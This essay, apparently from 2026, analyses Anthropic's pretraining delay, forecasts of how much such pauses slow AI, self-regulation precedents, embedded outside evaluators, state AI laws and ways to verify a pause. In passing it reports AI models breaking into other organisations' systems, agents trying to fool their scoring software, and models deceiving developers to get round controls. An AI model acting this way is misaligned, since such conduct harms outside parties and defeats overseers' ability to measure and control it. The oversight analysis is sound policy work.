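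Amodei also announced that more than 100 staff, including several senior leaders, were moving from building models to alignment, security and monitoring. Dozens of others had made the same move indefinitely in recent months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the new group came from the teams responsible for pushing the frontier. Losing them could slow Anthropic for much longer than six weeks, since they are not due to return in January.

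The other new measure is an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. AI companies increasingly use their best model to write code and run experiments for its successor, which could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to check it. Waiting gives staff time to find faults in a model before it influences the next one.

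### Why six weeks may buy only three days

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these measures slow AI development. It is a nonprofit research group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and it has proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group's model puts the effect of the pretraining delay on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days:

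```
2 days / 42 days ≈ 5%
3 days / 42 days ≈ 7%
```

Most of the six weeks disappears because research continues. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pretraining run would have taken 20 weeks from November, and that during the delay researchers find methods that make it 25% faster:

```
without the delay:  20 weeks
with the delay:     6 + 20 / 1.25 = 22 weeks
```

The finished model then arrives two weeks late instead of six. Dangerous capabilities may be delayed even less, because a new pretraining run is only one way to reach them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examined a related OpenAI idea to limit how good pretraining may become. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into AI researchers better than any human. They also warn that improvements discovered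 during a halt accumulate unused, so a company can catch up quickly once it restarts.

Using the same AI Futures model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay but has a larger effect in the forecast because it recurs with every new AI system. However, they point out that researchers can keep working with the previous system, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable.

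| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run put off by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

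These figures are less precise than they look. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and describes the estimates for the longer wait as medians of wide distributions. The figures for the waits are based on a company keeping up the waits throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The AI Futures Project also wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so a low estimate of a modest measure's effect supports its case. But it gave Anthropic credit for the 14-day wait, which makes it less likely that the group was just looking for something to criticise.

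### Amodei's case that six weeks is a lot

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are only a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would equal nearly half of that lead.

A six-week delay could halve Anthropic's lead in the short term and still slow its progress by only three days in the long term. For a few months in 2027, Anthropic might have a weaker product than it would otherwise have had, and lose customers to OpenAI. By the time anyone builds the much more capable systems that the AI Futures Project worries about, Anthropic could have made up nearly all of the lost time. The delay may therefore be a real sacrifice for the company while slowing AI progress worldwide very little.

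His comparison with China is more doubtful. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American advantage is mainly about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' head start in research. A six-week delay at one company would barely reduce that advantage.

Amodei argues more broadly that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer behaviour, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. A three-day halt could have a much larger effect if it made longer halts normal at other companies. Lifland similarly thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice for this way of slowing down. But Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's lead also pushes its rivals to race towards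 superintelligence, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

### A rise in the share price

Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days later, its shares opened roughly 7% higher after Amodei announced the training delay. By contrast, Merck's shares fell by about 27% on the day it withdrew Vioxx.

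The difference makes sense if investors react mainly to what a halt reveals, as they may do with product recalls. Anthropic was still selling all its current models, and Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had caused the delay, so the delay gave investors little bad news. They may also have thought that six weeks would cost the company very little, which would fit the AI Futures Project's estimate better than Amodei's description.

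One morning's trading can't show which explanation is right, or even that the delay caused the rise. The shares had traded for less than two weeks, and rumours that the company had not confirmed had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The studies of product recalls adjusted for movements in the rest of the market, but Nolan reports the unadjusted opening price. Still, another chief executive considering a pause now has one example in which investors did not punish the company.

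### Testing the November delay

The delay was timely for the model it affected, because Anthropic stopped before that model existed and did not wait for another incident. The break-ins earlier in the year had probably made the decision easier. The delay was less timely as a response to known risks, since Anthropic's security team had warned in April that the dangers were growing faster than the defences. Most teams had met the exit criteria of the spring security drive by early summer, yet in the autumn Anthropic still judged its security too weak for the next model.

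Whether the delay is performative depends on whether slowing AI or protecting the next model matters more. The delay does very little to slow AI. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's hope in September that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two", and by their figures the 14-day wait would provide about a tenth of one year. It could do much more to protect the next model, because better security and alignment in January would lower the risk however soon the model arrived. The transfer of more than 100 people suggests that Anthropic is serious about this second purpose, since an entirely cosmetic halt would not have needed them.

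Outsiders will find it hard to confirm that pretraining is late, because nobody outside Anthropic knew when it was supposed to start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a deception. That is plausible because so many staff have changed jobs because of the delay, but an employee might not know whether managers had ever expected to start in November. Figures for how Anthropic used its computers before and during the delay, like those OpenAI released for August, would be better evidence.

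The restart condition is also weak. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That is better than a delay of fixed length, but without a published standard, the company could be satisfied with whatever it has achieved by then.

The 14-day wait would be easier to verify. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an outside auditor a hash, a short code calculated from a model's exact weights, and use the model only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The hash would prove which version the developer had registered and when, without revealing the weights. The auditor would still need access to the developer's internal records to check whether anyone had used the model early. Anthropic would also have to define which new models are capable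 enough to require a wait. Otherwise, it could avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

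## Outside checks that make a promise to stop hold

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause 29 months after making it, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the original wording. Chemical makers, factory owners and nuclear operators have been making voluntary safety promises for much longer, and researchers have studied which of them kept their word.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the American industry's trade association started Responsible Care, which committed every member to codes of good practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

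King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. Federal law requires large plants to report the toxic chemicals they release each year, so the researchers could measure pollution without relying on the programme's own reports. Members improved no faster than the other companies.

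Any member of the programme could still have published truthful charts of its falling pollution. The whole industry was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Only a comparison with companies that had promised nothing showed how little the programme added.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that an industry's failure to regulate itself often harms all its members, not only the firm at fault. Members also share the benefit of a better reputation, so a firm can join a programme, enjoy the improved image and leave the work to others. The worst polluters may have the most to gain from joining.

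The industry's defenders replied in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care to improve. King has an obvious interest in that verdict, but the article usefully describes what successful programmes have in common: campaign groups or the threat of regulation press members to comply, and impartial outsiders often check that they do.

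### Factories that promised to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when such promises lead to real changes. They studied a sample of American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and tested whether compliance improved at some of these sites after they formally committed to finding and correcting their own violations.

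Sites were more likely to keep their promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

The finding about threats seems to contradict King and Lenox, who thought self-regulation was hard to sustain without sanctions, but both can be true if the timing of the threat matters. A company facing prosecution may promise whatever ends the case and then lose interest, while one that expects regular inspections has a reason to keep its promise as long as the inspections continue.

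The result about poor records is a reason to doubt that a serious accident will reform a company. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their commitments after their models broke into other organisations' systems. If AI companies behave like these factories, the ones with the most to correct will be the least likely to keep such commitments. The comparison is loose, though, because inspectors can measure a factory's emissions much more easily than the risk from an AI model.

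### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies, and it keeps their findings confidential. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits the industry's self-regulation with much of the improvement in nuclear safety that followed. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them.

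The main penalty is embarrassment. At an annual conference, INPO shows chief executives a ranking of plants in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. Executives whose plants rank near the bottom have to face peers who understand the ranking and whose own businesses are at risk.

Embarrassment did not always work by itself. INPO had complained to the managers of Peach Bottom for years before the NRC closed the plant in 1987, and its criticism helped force out the company's leaders only after the closure. Its inspections also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which went on for at least four years. Rees could not repeat King and Lenox's comparison, because every American operator belonged to INPO and the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period.

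AI companies have some of the same shared interest. Amodei wrote in September that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other how their plants worked. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and neither would want the other's engineers inspecting its training runs. They have invited independent organisations instead.

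### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing only the finished model is too late to catch many dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, an evaluator that began as a nonprofit, looks for scheming, meaning an AI model secretly working against its developer. It wants to do this testing during development itself, but the timing supports its argument, since the model mainly responsible for the break-in was never meant for release.

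Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR had begun to receive access close to an employee's. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what they publish.

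A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research will look for scheming, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the nonprofit Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked more like contract work.

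| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A few models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic may redact but not veto | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
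| Power to stop work | None | None | None |

OpenAI's terms are still much better than its earlier ones. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications. Apollo Research can now say publicly what limited its work, a right it calls essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm.

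Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports that criticism, stating that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives all the findings unredacted.

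### What METR could and could not say

Outside reviewers can catch flaws in a company's safety argument, as METR had already shown. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. The company had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and loosely worded to show much, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

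This was a useful correction, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. But METR published its review in May, after people had been using the model for months. If the conclusion had been wrong, the review would have come too late to prevent the release.

With deeper access, METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one example. In its public August report, Anthropic called the boost that AI gave its research significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two, and said this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

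The public statement may have been true, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much it left out. An evaluator could test a statement about a pause in the same way. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to share its main conclusions, but readers must take them largely on trust.

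It therefore matters how much METR can be trusted. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

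In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the technology critic David Karpf (2026) makes a similar complaint about Amodei's comparison with banking, where government supervisors work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. He thinks METR's position is closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen large fees, whereas Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. METR's work on the February report was also more critical than the comparison with Andersen suggests, but Karpf's point about penalties still holds.

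None of these evaluators can order a company to stop. A data monitoring committee in a drug trial can also only advise, but the trial's sponsor usually needs a regulator's approval to sell the drug. METR's main sanction is publicity. Commenters on an AI Futures Project post pointed out that Anthropic could end the arrangement, and it might want to do so just when a finding could delay its training. People would probably notice if METR left, and that would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation. The company accepted that kind of damage in February when it dropped its pledge to pause.

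Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. One way to increase that influence would be to have an evaluator's warning trigger an automatic pause. The company would keep the final decision, but it could end the pause only by publishing its reasons for overruling the evaluator.

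### State laws

States can make some of these promises binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger or a violation of SB 53.

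New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

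California requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which could help to enforce a pause. If a company's framework says that it will stop training when a model fails a certain test, continuing would break the law. But a company can leave such a promise out, or remove it and publish its reasons within 30 days. A promise that appears only in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy lacks the same legal force.

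The fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. For the smallest company the law covers, that is

```
$1 million / $500 million = 0.2% of a year's revenue
```

or less than a day's sales. A company that expected a halt to cost more than that would save money by continuing and paying the fine, unless it feared the publicity more.

Incident reports have a different limitation, since California's law may not require one when nobody is hurt. It defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face break-in caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to fool the software that scored them, so the break-in might qualify, but a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that it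 did not. The law would better support timely halts if it clearly covered escapes that hurt nobody.

These laws mainly require companies to disclose information, and fines are the usual penalty for refusing. They do not give state officials a general power to stop a training run. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped it after negotiations with the governor. The Illinois audits may reveal broken promises sooner, but any that an auditor finds in 2028 will still involve work already done.

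### Whether Washington could force a halt

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make companies slow down, with little preparation. One reader objected that no federal statute mentions training runs or limits on computing power. The government might try the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to get factories to produce more in an emergency, and a court might not let the government use it to make data centres do less. The reader estimated that a new law and the rules to enforce it would take four to six years.

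Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic, as another reader pointed out, but both emergencies were already visible to everyone. A halt meant to prevent the first AI catastrophe would have to come before a visible emergency gave Congress a reason to act that quickly.

Some commenters in the same discussion claimed that the executive branch had already blocked releases and pressured OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 without legal authority. They cited no order, date or document, so their claims do not establish that a forced halt happened. An informal order of that kind would also be a poor model. The NRC at least had a legal standard for safety at Davis-Besse, but a company that stops after a private call from an official may not know what it must fix before restarting, and the public may never learn that anything stopped.

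### Stopping together

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later listed 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research and advance too fast for people to control the results, while every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

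The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but it did not call for a slowdown itself. This helps explain how people who run competing companies could all sign it. OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since halted some work alone, but those halts were short or narrow, so they are weak evidence against Gao's claim. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

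Competition law makes that difficult. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

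American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and they cannot easily defend such an agreement by citing good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. But the subscribers would have to show that the companies reached an agreement, and the events of August suggest that they did not, since OpenAI was pausing some of its work while Anthropic said it had no need to pause.

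Even a weak legal case may deter companies from agreeing to stop on the same day, although stopping together costs each of them least. In the invented example of two rival firms, it cut the cost of a day's halt from $5 million to $1 million. A law could reduce the cost in the same way without an agreement, because it would bind every company.

Amodei proposed such a law in November. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and let the government block dangerous training. That last power would fill the largest gap in the state laws. Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, which Mowshowitz notes with approval.

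*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Karpf had already objected in September that AI companies should not set the pace for their own industry. Karpf agrees that development should slow down, but expects any rules Anthropic supports to give the company an advantage. Karpf thinks strictly enforced liability for hacking by AI models would soon persuade companies to slow down.

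Karpf has a point about Anthropic's interests, since a company that already has METR in its offices would spend little to comply with a law requiring embedded evaluators. But a compulsory wait before using a new model would hurt the company with the best model most, and Anthropic is at or near the front. One can also support a rule that Anthropic proposed without giving the company any part in enforcing it. Liability could discourage break-ins like those of 2026, but a bankrupt company could not pay for a catastrophe, so the government would still need a way to stop dangerous work beforehand.

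### Checking that a training pause is real

Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would need different evidence for each part of a company's claim that it has paused.

| Claim | How it could mislead | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "We have delayed a training run" | The run was never due to start sooner | A dated plan, lodged with the evaluator before the announcement |
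| "Training has stopped" | The work has moved to other machines | Records of computing use at every site, including rented machines, before and during the pause |
| "We are not using the new model" | Staff are using a slightly altered copy | A registered hash of the weights, and logs of which models staff use |
| "The problem is fixed" | Managers chose the standard after seeing the results | Tests and pass marks set when the pause began, with an outsider running the tests |

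The records of computing use do not have to be perfect to expose a secret pretraining run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run needs 100,000 chips for 12 weeks, and that the evaluator can account for all but 10,000 of the company's chips. If the company secretly used all of those during a six-week pause, it could complete

```
(10,000 × 6) / (100,000 × 12) = 5% of the run
```

A company would gain very little by cheating. Checking a pause in research is much harder, because a few thousand chips may be enough to test ideas that speed up the next run. An evaluator would have to read the experiment records and talk to the researchers to find out what they were doing.

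Some evidence could also reach the public directly. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's release of figures on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means pretraining is producing better models. A long pause in pretraining should appear as a flat stretch in that record, although the record would not show improvements from later stages of training.

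Current agreements restrict much of the evidence that outsiders would want. Anthropic says it cannot publicly share commercially sensitive details such as computing and training information, which would show whether a run had stopped. Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model whose training is paused is likely to be one of these. The companies have good reasons to protect some of this information from rivals and thieves, but an evaluator could confirm a pause without revealing it. For example, METR could state that it had seen the original schedule, accounted for at least 95% of the company's chips and found no sign of the delayed run.

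The evaluator would need that access throughout the pause, since company records examined afterwards might be incomplete. It would also need permission to report immediately if work resumed early. When OpenAI restarted training after its second pause in 2026, the public didn't find out for 22 days. An evaluator inside the company could have announced the restart the same day.
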